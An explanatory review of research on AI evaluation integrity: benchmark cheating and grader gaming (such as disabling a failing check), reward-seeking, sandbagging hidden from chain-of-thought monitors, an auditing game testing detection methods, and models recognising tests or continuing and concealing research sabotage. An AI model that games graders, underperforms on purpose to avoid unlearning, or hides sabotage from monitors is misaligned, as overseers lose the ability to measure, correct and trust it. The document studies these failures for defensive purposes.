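METR found the model's fairly overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI and METR could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also have detected worse tendencies. But a sharp drop in detected cheating in a later model would be hard to interpret. The model might have stopped cheating, or it might have learned in training to avoid detection.

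### Leaked answers and fooled graders

Testers can prevent some cheating by closing the loopholes that allow it. Hamin and Edelman sort the cases of cheating in CAISI's older transcripts into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring so that its solution scores well without accomplishing the intended task.

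Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, is vulnerable to contamination because competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 used published solutions to solve a challenge, and one in which OpenAI's earlier o3 did. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented all the cheating, because agents also found a flag (the answer to a challenge) that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Contamination also affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to repair real bugs in public software. On two of its tasks, o3 looked up a later version of the software in which the maintainers had fixed the bug.

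OpenAI's o4-mini provided the clearest example of grader gaming. It was asked to fix a bug that made one of a program's built-in checks fail. It disabled the check instead, and the solution passed. CAISI found five such cases for o4-mini among 498 tasks.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. It occurred in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, and each type of cheating occurred in 0.1% to 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. The rate was higher on a test of known software flaws, where 4.8% of runs succeeded by causing the required effect without exploiting the flaw. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so the cheating was partly due to how those tasks were designed. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models checked for guessing on Cybench guessed at flags, but none guessed correctly.

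More recent models may cheat successfully far more often. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 of them on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The models passed 41.5% of runs with the basic prompt, 26.1% without cheating and about 15% by cheating. This rate of successful cheating is some 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so the growth over time may be smaller.

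Testers can counter grader gaming by repairing the scoring, for instance by adding checks the model cannot see. They can counter contamination by restricting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, and in its cyber evaluations it limits internet access to software installation and a list of approved sites. However, a model tested under these restrictions may score below what it could do for an attacker who gives it open internet access.

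### When the rules are unclear

Some of what testers call cheating may be an honest mistake, and testers sometimes make mistakes in their own instructions. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that its Cybench instructions did not prohibit models from looking up answers online. Its instructions for the test of known flaws did not say that the model must use the specified flaw, so a model that crashed the server with meaningless traffic had produced the effect the prompt asked for. Another rule was too broad because it barred models from looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do.

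CAISI rewrote these rules, which also reduced false alarms from its transcript review tool. METR likewise believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The same problem can arise under AISI's definition, because it includes actions that testers consider out of scope even though no rule forbids them, and a model may not know which actions those are.

Clearer rules reduce cheating but don't end it, which suggests that unclear rules are only part of the explanation. Kouremetis tested two stricter prompts. One told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. The other listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell by about three quarters, from 33.0% with the basic prompt to 8.5% with the harshest one. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating,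 four cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the methods shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for the runs in which AISI saw a model reason about whether a step would be cheating and then take it.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

One proposed cause of cheating is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a shortcut fools the grader, training strengthens the shortcut too, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a broader tendency that they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has an internal representation of its grader and does what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples,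 a user asks a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

This tendency is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created cases where the grader's preference conflicted with the developer's. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did this because a capable model might treat a preference stated only in the prompt as false or as a sign of a test.

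In early trials they described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please another party inferred that this party must want the same thing. So they made two copies of each model. For the first copy, the documents described a grader G that prefers some feature f and another party D, such as the developer or the users, that prefers its opposite. For the second copy they swapped the preferences. The measure is

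gap = (rate of f when G wants f and D does not) − (rate of f when D wants f and G does not).

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the other party.

The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the developer.

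Another experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to complete its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents swapped those preferences, it broke the promise in 9%. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap came from the drop when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

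The results closest to evaluation cheating come from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with a grader the models could fool. Both learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured an average gap of 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

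A reward-seeking model would have a reason to cheat on a capability evaluation, because an automatic scorer gives full marks for a flag even if the model stole it. This fits AISI's view that training matters more than capability, but the o3 experiment included none of the five models AISI tested. It followed a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training a released model receives. A model can also learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to please a grader.

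Reward-seeking also makes it harder to tell whether models cheat because the rules are unclear. The warning in Kouremetis's harshest prompt would correct a model that had misunderstood the task, but it would also give a reward-seeking model a reason to stop cheating, since cheating would no longer get it a pass. Testers could separate the two explanations by stating the same clear rules in every run and varying only whether the model has reason to believe anyone enforces them. If models cheated more when enforcement seemed absent, misunderstanding could not explain the difference.

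## How models can hide abilities, and whether testers can tell

Sandbagging is more dangerous for a regulator than cheating because it hides an ability instead of exaggerating one. Researchers have produced sandbagging many times since 2024, but how much a result implies about ordinary tests depends on how they produced it. In some experiments they tell the model to do badly, and in others they give it a reason to do badly and let it decide whether to. The most serious finding would be a model that sandbagged in a routine evaluation without being given an instruction or a reason.

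### Models told to underperform

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that a prompt could make language models do badly specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI has since confirmed that even openly available models several generations behind the frontier can subtly underperform when asked. It adds that such models can maintain their scores on harmless tasks and that automated monitors are easier to fool when the task is complex.

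Some models can also control how badly they do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then asked it to hit a target accuracy. Models that reasoned better and followed instructions better were more prone to sandbag in this sense. This fits Cacioli's results, in which small models mostly failed to underperform when told to. Neither experiment shows what a model would do unasked, because both tested how models respond to instructions.

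By September 2026, at least one model could also hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, and the model underperformed in evaluations without the monitors noticing. It also controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and puts less incriminating material in it. Transformer quotes OpenAI's warning in the card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

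### Models given a reason to underperform

In a 2025 test, OpenAI and Apollo Research told o3 that high scores on a chemistry test would have consequences, and then gave it the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI risk, explains that the questions came from a dangerous-capability evaluation and that the consequences could include "unlearning", which means training the ability away. In one chain of thought that the review reprints, o3 mentioned the possibility of degrading its performance on purpose to avoid detection, and called this a "devious alignment scenario". But o3 also seems to have guessed what the testers were looking for, and may have been responding to that guess. More generally, the review finds that some models score lower, in some experimental settings, when researchers tell them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

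How persuasive does the reason have to be? Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tried this on three older models. Each took several tests in a simulated file system that contained a document about what the scores were for. In the control version, a low score would trigger unlearning, so the model had every reason to do well. In the simple warning, a score above 50% would trigger it. Another language model then rewrote the warning for up to ten rounds to make it more alarming. These are the scores on multiple-choice arithmetic:

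| Model | Control | Simple warning | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |

The simple warning had almost no effect on two of the models and a small effect on the third. With the rewritten warnings, GPT-4o-mini scored far below chance on an ordinary multiple-choice test, so it must have been avoiding answers it knew. It was much worse at failing deliberately on harder material. On MMLU questions that it could normally answer, GPT-4o-mini's reasoning showed an intent to fail but the model still submitted the right answer 78% of the time. In one case it decided in its reasoning to answer B for the sake of self-preservation, then submitted A, which was correct.

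The rewritten warnings may have done more than give the models a reason to fail. They included invented testimony from models that had supposedly lost their abilities, and text that forceful is close to an instruction. Chaudhary argues that the models were not just complying, because replacing their reasoning with reasoning from the control run restored the right answer in 99.3% of 2,419 cases. But the replacement gives the model a worked solution, so it would probably restore the right answer whatever caused the failure. Chaudhary's abstract also mentions sandbagging that leaves no trace in the chain of thought, but the detailed results contain almost no such cases.

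Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, found that sandbagging depends heavily on whether the model believes the reason it is given for doing so. They prompted Kimi K2.6, a newer version of the Chinese model in the reward-seeking experiments, to act as a model with a hidden goal. It never sandbagged on ordinary data-analysis questions, but when each question came with a note that high performance would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research, it sandbagged on 43% of them. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that supported the note, much as Højmark and colleagues had done with o3, the rate rose to 96%.

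Kimi's chain of thought explains most of the rise. Before the extra training, Kimi doubted the note about half the time, and when it did, it nearly always answered properly. When it accepted the note, it sandbagged in about 95% of cases. The prompt assigned Kimi a role, so these figures do not show how often it would sandbag by itself. They do suggest that a low rate in an experiment like the one on o3 could occur because the model does not believe what it is told. In an actual dangerous-capability evaluation, the consequences are real and developers publish the policies that set them out, so a model could learn about them in training without an experimenter planting the idea.

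### Whether any model sandbags unprompted

AISI states in its December 2025 Trends Report that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there is no evidence yet of any attempting it spontaneously. To check, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no case where a model's chain of thought included reasoning about an intent to underperform.

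By the rule of three, 2,700 clean runs put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.1% if the monitor catches every case, or below about 1% if it catches only one in ten. If a model sandbags without writing anything revealing, the transcripts give no bound, and AISI accepts that its monitor may have missed some kinds of sandbagging. Still, there is some reason to expect spontaneous cases to be rare. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier post about this work, points out that a model would have to recognise when to underperform and do so by a plausible amount, consistently over many runs.

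Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that lists its findings by model, reports evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed in September 2025. In March 2026 it reported low rates of sandbagging in a near-final version of GPT-5.4, comparable to those of earlier models. These results probably belong with the evidence from o3, because Apollo's scheming evaluations are usually stress tests in which the model has something to gain. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, goes further than AISI and describes growing empirical evidence that sandbagging already occurs. That fairly describes what models do in constructed scenarios, but it does not establish that any model has hidden an ability in a routine evaluation.

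In a 2026 study, Haroen and colleagues looked for models that behave well only because they think someone is watching. They placed 13 open-weight models in transparent tests where a misaligned action would avert some threat, such as decommissioning, and found none that reliably fit this description. The study tested for misbehaviour rather than low scores, so it supports AISI's position only indirectly. By contrast, Transformer that year quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that GPT-6 Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks. Williams is well placed to know but was not reporting a measurement.

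AISI looked for sandbagging in what models wrote, and OpenAI has now shown that a leading model can keep signs of it out of the text, at least when asked to. Transcripts that show no sandbagging are therefore less reassuring than before, though none of this overturns AISI's position.

### How the auditing game worked

A model can underperform without scheming to. Taylor and colleagues mention failed attempts to delete an ability, and training that stops a model from openly refusing requests but leaves it doing them badly. A developer could also train a model to fail dangerous-capability evaluations on purpose. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published an auditing game to find out whether testers can catch these kinds of underperformance.

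The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A "red team" of three or four people built five models, some of which sandbagged. A "blue team" of about the same size then had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

To mark the blue team's answers, the researchers had to know each model's true ability. They used password-locking, so that each sandbagger did badly only without its password. The difference between its scores with and without the password showed how much it was holding back. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some task, and the password could not contain any hint about how to solve the task.

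The gain also had to pass a statistical check on 100 questions called McNemar's test, which looks only at questions whose result changes. If the model gets b questions right only with the password and c right only without it, a common form of the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A gain of ten questions passes easily if b is 10 and c is 0, which gives 10. It fails if b is 30 and c is 20, which gives 2, because a model that changes its answers so often could gain ten questions by luck.

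The researchers required harmless models to score within five points of the models they came from, because they could not reliably show that a lower-scoring model had really lost the ability. Testers outside the game have the same problem, and they have no password that would resolve it.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, started as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The red team trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when locked. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Of the three harmless decoys, Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked like a larger model. Oak shared Baobab's odd habits, so the blue team could not take those habits as evidence that a model was not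 sandbagging.

The tests covered general reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each suspect model with the small Llama, which it knew to be harmless, but not with the other suspect models. This rule simulates the position of a tester who has only one untrusted model.

### One right out of five, then two

The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could. The table gives its overall estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

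| Model | True nature | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team had accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and described Cedar, a sandbagger, as "the only model that should be deployed". It was right only about Oak, the other sandbagger. In the second phase, it caught Cedar and narrowly cleared Maple, a harmless decoy, but it also wrongly cleared Oak. Oak and Maple both ended on 49%, so the team had no real basis for telling which was the sandbagger.

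The high figures are probably exaggerated. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%, which rewarded it for sounding sure. A weak team does not fully explain the mistakes. In an easier trial game, with 40 person-hours and models that had no misleading habits, the blue team accused none of the harmless models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and was moderately suspicious of the other.

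### Reading transcripts and questioning the model

Reading transcripts had worked in the trial game because one sandbagger's errors were obviously deliberate, but Cedar's looked genuine. One question lists a clarinet, five trombones, four chairs and various other things, and asks how many musical instruments there are. With the password, Cedar correctly answers 11. Without it, Cedar counts the five trombones as one instrument, includes the chairs despite noting that they are not instruments, and answers 8. The small Llama it was imitating makes similar mistakes and answers 6. Cedar's chain of thought contained no plan to fail, because training had directly taught the model to make such errors.

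Some harmless models also looked suspicious in the transcripts. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's science answers found its 49.9% accuracy suspicious because it was so close to half. The blue team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, but Yew was a small model that was not sandbagging. The padding had led the team to expect more of it. The team also noticed that Oak kept making mistakes with its tools in the hacking challenges. This was how Oak sandbagged, but the small Llama sometimes made such mistakes too. AISI describes the same difficulty in its own monitoring, where false alarms increase on harder tasks because models make more honest mistakes.

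Prompting was the main source of the blue team's first-phase errors. The team gave the models worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected a sandbagger to improve much more than a harmless model. But Cedar improved less than Yew. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, which is why the team caught it, but harmless models gained as much from prompts unrelated to the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the small Llama was a poor guide to normal gains.

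Asking the models outright did not help, since the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the others. Later work shows that even a confession would have been weak evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on three of them. It agreed that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations, and that it sandbagged on hacking challenges when it had tools. The red team had trained these faults into Cedar and Oak, but the unmodified model had neither. The small Llama falsely confessed on six questions.

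### Probes of internal activity

If the text gives nothing away, a tester with white-box access can look at the network's internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a very simple classifier that weights these numbers and adds them up:

score = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates two sets of examples. For the deception probes, the blue team told each model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character and followed the instruction with a statement. The team trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart, then applied it to the evaluation transcripts and averaged the scores over all tokens. A high average means the model's internal state resembles its state when it plays a dishonest character, which suggests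 but does not prove that it is underperforming.

The probe came closest to working of anything the blue team tried in the first phase. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. They fell even after the researchers accounted for whether Cedar's answers were correct, so the probe was not merely detecting errors. Yet the team gave Cedar only a 25% chance of sandbagging, because it did not trust the probes enough to let them outweigh the transcripts, which showed no sign of sandbagging.

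The team had reasons to doubt its probes. Baobab's double negatives set off its probe, and the team could see this but could not cleanly correct for it. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. Oak's probe failed altogether. A useful check for such failures was to tell a model to sandbag and see whether its probe score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe, but this left it without one for a model that was in fact sandbagging. The team also could not be sure that a suspect model behaved honestly in the ordinary conversations used as the baseline.

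AISI's other experiments also had mixed results. With small models, deception probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read the text got worse as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a multi-step task that involved tools, both lost accuracy.

The researchers tried more methods once they knew which models were which. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features, revealed some related to errors and hedging in Cedar and Oak. But the original Llama showed a prominent feature for refusing unethical requests on these tests, although it had refused nothing, and a blue team might have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

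They also tried "fuzzing", which adds random noise to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting the sandbagging more than the ability underneath. The measure is

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / normal accuracy.

The ratio ξ averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. Some of this small gain may be luck, because picking the best of many noisy results tends to raise the ratio. In models that were only prompted to sandbag, ξ was typically about 2. A method that works well on prompted sandbagging may therefore be nearly useless when the sandbagging comes from training, and much of the research on detection has used prompts.

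### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task that the suspect model struggled with. The team trained the suspect model on this transcript many times and retested it on the same evaluation. One example might be enough to bring out an ability the model already had, but it should teach little to a model that lacked the ability.

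This worked completely on the sandbaggers. Cedar always ended up scoring higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than unlock what Oak was hiding. The size of a gain is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model was hiding.

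The same treatment also improved models that were not hiding any abilities. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small Llama gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win or draw by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Excluding tic-tac-toe, a cut-off of 20 points would have separated Oak from Baobab, but testers could have chosen that number only in hindsight.

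This is why removing sandbagging proved easier than detecting it. To remove it, testers only have to make sure that no model is left underperforming, and it does no harm if an honest model improves too. Baobab's gain means that its first score was too low and the new one is a better lower bound on its ability. To detect sandbagging, testers also have to know why the score rose. Removing it may be enough for a decision about safeguards, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before dangerous-capability evaluations. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A developer would respond very differently to a botched deletion than to a model concealing its abilities to serve some aim.

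A demonstration has to come from the right task to expose sandbagging. When the blue team trained Cedar on a science question, its hacking score rose by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, so one example could expose sandbagging on other tasks. But when the team trained Oak on reasoning and coding, its performance on the hacking challenges did not improve. The team took this as a sign that Oak was not sandbagging and changed its correct verdict to a wrong one. A model that hides a single dangerous ability would pass any check that relied on training it on other tasks.

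For open-ended work such as research, testers may have no perfect answers to train the model on. If they can at least judge its results, they could use reinforcement learning instead, but that works by strengthening successful attempts, and a model that fails every time produces none. A model might also perform well wherever it detects training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Nobody in the game tested these possibilities. Even when such answers exist, outside testers often lack the access they would need to train the model.

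As a less resource-intensive alternative, the blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had brought out hidden abilities in similar models in earlier studies. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but no sandbagging model improved and most scores fell. Testers who receive a helpful-only model therefore should not assume that it is also performing at its full ability.

### How far the results carry over to real models

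With five models and one blue team, the final scores carry little statistical weight. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase result does not show that the methods are worse than guessing. The success of training is also less certain than it sounds. It worked on both sandbaggers, but if its true success rate were p, two successes in a row would have probability p², and

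p² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.22.

A method that works less than a quarter of the time could thus still succeed on two out of two models. Such a low success rate is unlikely for password-locked models, because earlier studies also found the locks easy to remove with a little training. Those studies are weaker evidence about models that sandbag for other reasons. Cedar and Oak were also similar to each other, since both were built from the same original model and trained to imitate the same small model.

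The result about transcripts is more certain, because it needs only one example. Cedar proves that a model can sandbag without leaving signs in its outputs that a determined team will find. It doesn't show how often such a model would arise without someone building it.

Real cases of sandbagging may be easier to catch. The red team trained its models to fail without having to think about it, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work out when to do so and by how much. A monitor might catch that reasoning in the chain of thought. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom say the results are consistent with this kind of monitoring catching many cases today. They also suspect that Cedar and Oak do not represent themselves as sandbagging and have merely acquired a reflex. Probes and direct questions might work better on a model that does represent itself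 as sandbagging, as they did on one of the models in the trial game. Real harmless models would also not usually have habits that a red team had chosen to cause confusion.

Other differences could make real sandbagging harder to detect or remove than it was in the game. A password-locked model does not resist when testers train the lock away, but a model that sandbagged to protect some aim might. All the tests in the game had clear right answers, and underperformance in open-ended research would be harder to recognise. Testers also have less hope of catching a model reasoning about sandbagging than when Taylor and Bloom wrote, because GPT-6 Astra can keep such reasoning out of its chain of thought when told to. It might not do so unasked, and harder tasks might still force it to show its reasoning.

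The experiment on Kimi suggests a way to look for sandbagging that needs neither a password nor a readable chain of thought. Testers give a model an ordinary task, then give it the same task with a note that high scores will count as dangerous, and compare the results. The first score shows what the model can do, much as the password did for Cedar. If the second is clearly lower, the model is responding to the supposed consequences. Training the model on documents that support the note makes the note more believable and the drop larger. This training can also damage the model's reasoning, so testers have to check that it hasn't lowered the first score. Haroen and colleagues have tried this only on a model they had instructed to play the part of a sandbagger. They also warn that finding no drop proves nothing, since the model may not have believed the note.

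## How knowing it is a test changes a model's behaviour

A model has to recognise that it is being tested before it can underperform only in tests or behave well only while someone is watching. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology experiments, in which people who know the test conditions act differently. According to the paper, a model might do the same to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

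Evaluation awareness involves three questions that researchers can measure separately:

1. Can the model tell a test from real use when someone asks it to?
2. Does it consider unprompted whether it is in a test?
3. Does it behave differently as a result?

A model can do the first two without the third, much as a driver may know that an examiner is in the car and drive as usual. A little algebra shows what each question contributes. Suppose testers measure how often a model does something harmful. Let r be the share of test runs in which it believes it is in a test, and d the share of comparable real jobs in which it wrongly believes the same. Let b_T be its rate of harmful behaviour when it believes it is in a test, and b_R its rate when it believes the work is real. If nothing but this belief separates the two settings, then

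rate in tests − rate in real use = (r − d)(b_T − b_R).

The first two questions help testers estimate r and d, and the third concerns b_T − b_R. Suppose a model does harm in 10% of the jobs it believes are real, never does harm when it suspects a test, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises 20% of its test runs, the tests will show a harm rate of 8%, close to the true 10%. If it recognises 96%, they will show 0.4%. But if the model behaves the same whatever it believes, the tests are accurate even if it recognises every one. If b_T is higher than b_R, the tests overstate the harm.

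To measure b_T − b_R, testers have to change the model's belief while keeping the scenario the same, which is hard. They cannot rely on comparing the runs in which the model mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't. Extreme scenarios may make the model most suspicious and also tempt it most, so the two groups may differ in more than the model's belief.

### Telling a simulated coding session from a real one

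AISI examined the first two questions in its first case study on sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to deliberately do a piece of safety research badly. An automatic grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these runs and found only false alarms.

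The simulation builds on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the user and invents the output of the tools that the tested model calls. The basic version is often recognisable as a test because the tools are suspiciously convenient or their output is obviously fake. AISI's researchers therefore reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools and its way of managing long sessions.

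To test whether the simulation was convincing, the researchers collected records of AISI's own work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the tested models then did the same tasks in the simulation. The researchers showed a model one real and one simulated session of the same kind of work and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. In a separate check, they loaded a single session into the model's context and asked whether it had been an evaluation.

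At best, the models did little better than guessing when they compared a real session with a simulated one. Opus 4.5 was the most accurate at 62% (chance is 50%), and most of the models scored below chance. GPT-5 did not take part. The comparison is flawed because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each simulated session came from the model judging it. The two Opus models could have noticed a difference in style that had nothing to do with the simulation.

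The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models' reasoning often described them as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real sessions. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore separates test awareness driven by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from test awareness driven by the task. The new simulation removed most of the environmental clues, but a request to help make future models less inclined to protect themselves still looks like a test, however realistic the tools are.

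Two of AISI's findings appear to conflict because they concern different kinds of task. The near-chance result was for ordinary coding tasks. After its next round of testing, in April 2026, AISI warned that every model it had tested could reliably distinguish its sabotage scenarios from deployment data when asked. Greater capability is not needed to explain the difference, because the older models could already recognise the sabotage scenarios.

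Souly and colleagues argue that recognising the task may undermine a test less than it seems to. A model that became suspicious whenever it received a sensitive research task would be just as suspicious when a real company gave it one, so r and d in the formula would be equal and the test results would carry over. But this holds only if real work contains the same mix of tasks, and the researchers think models probably do not yet work on many tasks with such high stakes. Real work may also make a model less suspicious in ways that a simulation can't, for instance through months of consistent project history. Real safety research sessions from inside an AI company would provide a better comparison, but AISI had only its own coding sessions.

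### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

In the April round, none of the four models sabotaged research unprompted in AISI's 297 scenarios, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. This result is more informative than the clean result in the first case study because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused the safety research tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had often refused them, and a refusal gives no evidence about how a model would do the work.

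The same round introduced a continuation test. A separate model first writes a realistic record of a research session in which an agent is sabotaging the work. The testers cut the record off partway through and give the first part to the tested model as the history of its task. The model then continues from there, and may report and correct the earlier sabotage or actively continue it.

Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but presented its work to the user as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know the reason for this difference.

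These percentages do not estimate how often the models would sabotage real research. The test places a model in a situation it may never meet, although a company that runs several models could have one take over another's work. It is also unclear whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it. The test is useful partly because it can distinguish between models, whereas every model scored zero on the unprompted version.

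All four models could recognise AISI's scenarios as tests when asked, but three of them still sometimes continued the sabotage. So the ability to recognise a test does not guarantee good behaviour in it. The fourth model, Opus 4.7, never continued the sabotage, but this is harder to interpret. Its training may have made it more honest, or it may have treated a half-finished act of sabotage as an obvious trap.

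In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real, because models sometimes justify that belief with invalid reasoning.

AISI's scenarios did predict one aspect of how the models would behave outside them. During the first case study, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help with a project that altered transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were being evaluated. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing the integrity of evaluations, and helped only after the researcher wrote a set of questions and answers justifying the work. Opus 4.5 refused even then. These are anecdotes, but they match the high refusal rates in the tests.

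### How often models suspect a test

A model can be good at recognising tests without often considering, unprompted, whether it is in one. When AISI asked models to distinguish sabotage scenarios from real sessions, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted about half as often. With reasoning switched on, it did so in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Without reasoning, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. Souly and colleagues counted even hypothetical mentions of a test, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

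More recent models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apollo Research saw so much of this suspicion in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6, it named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment.

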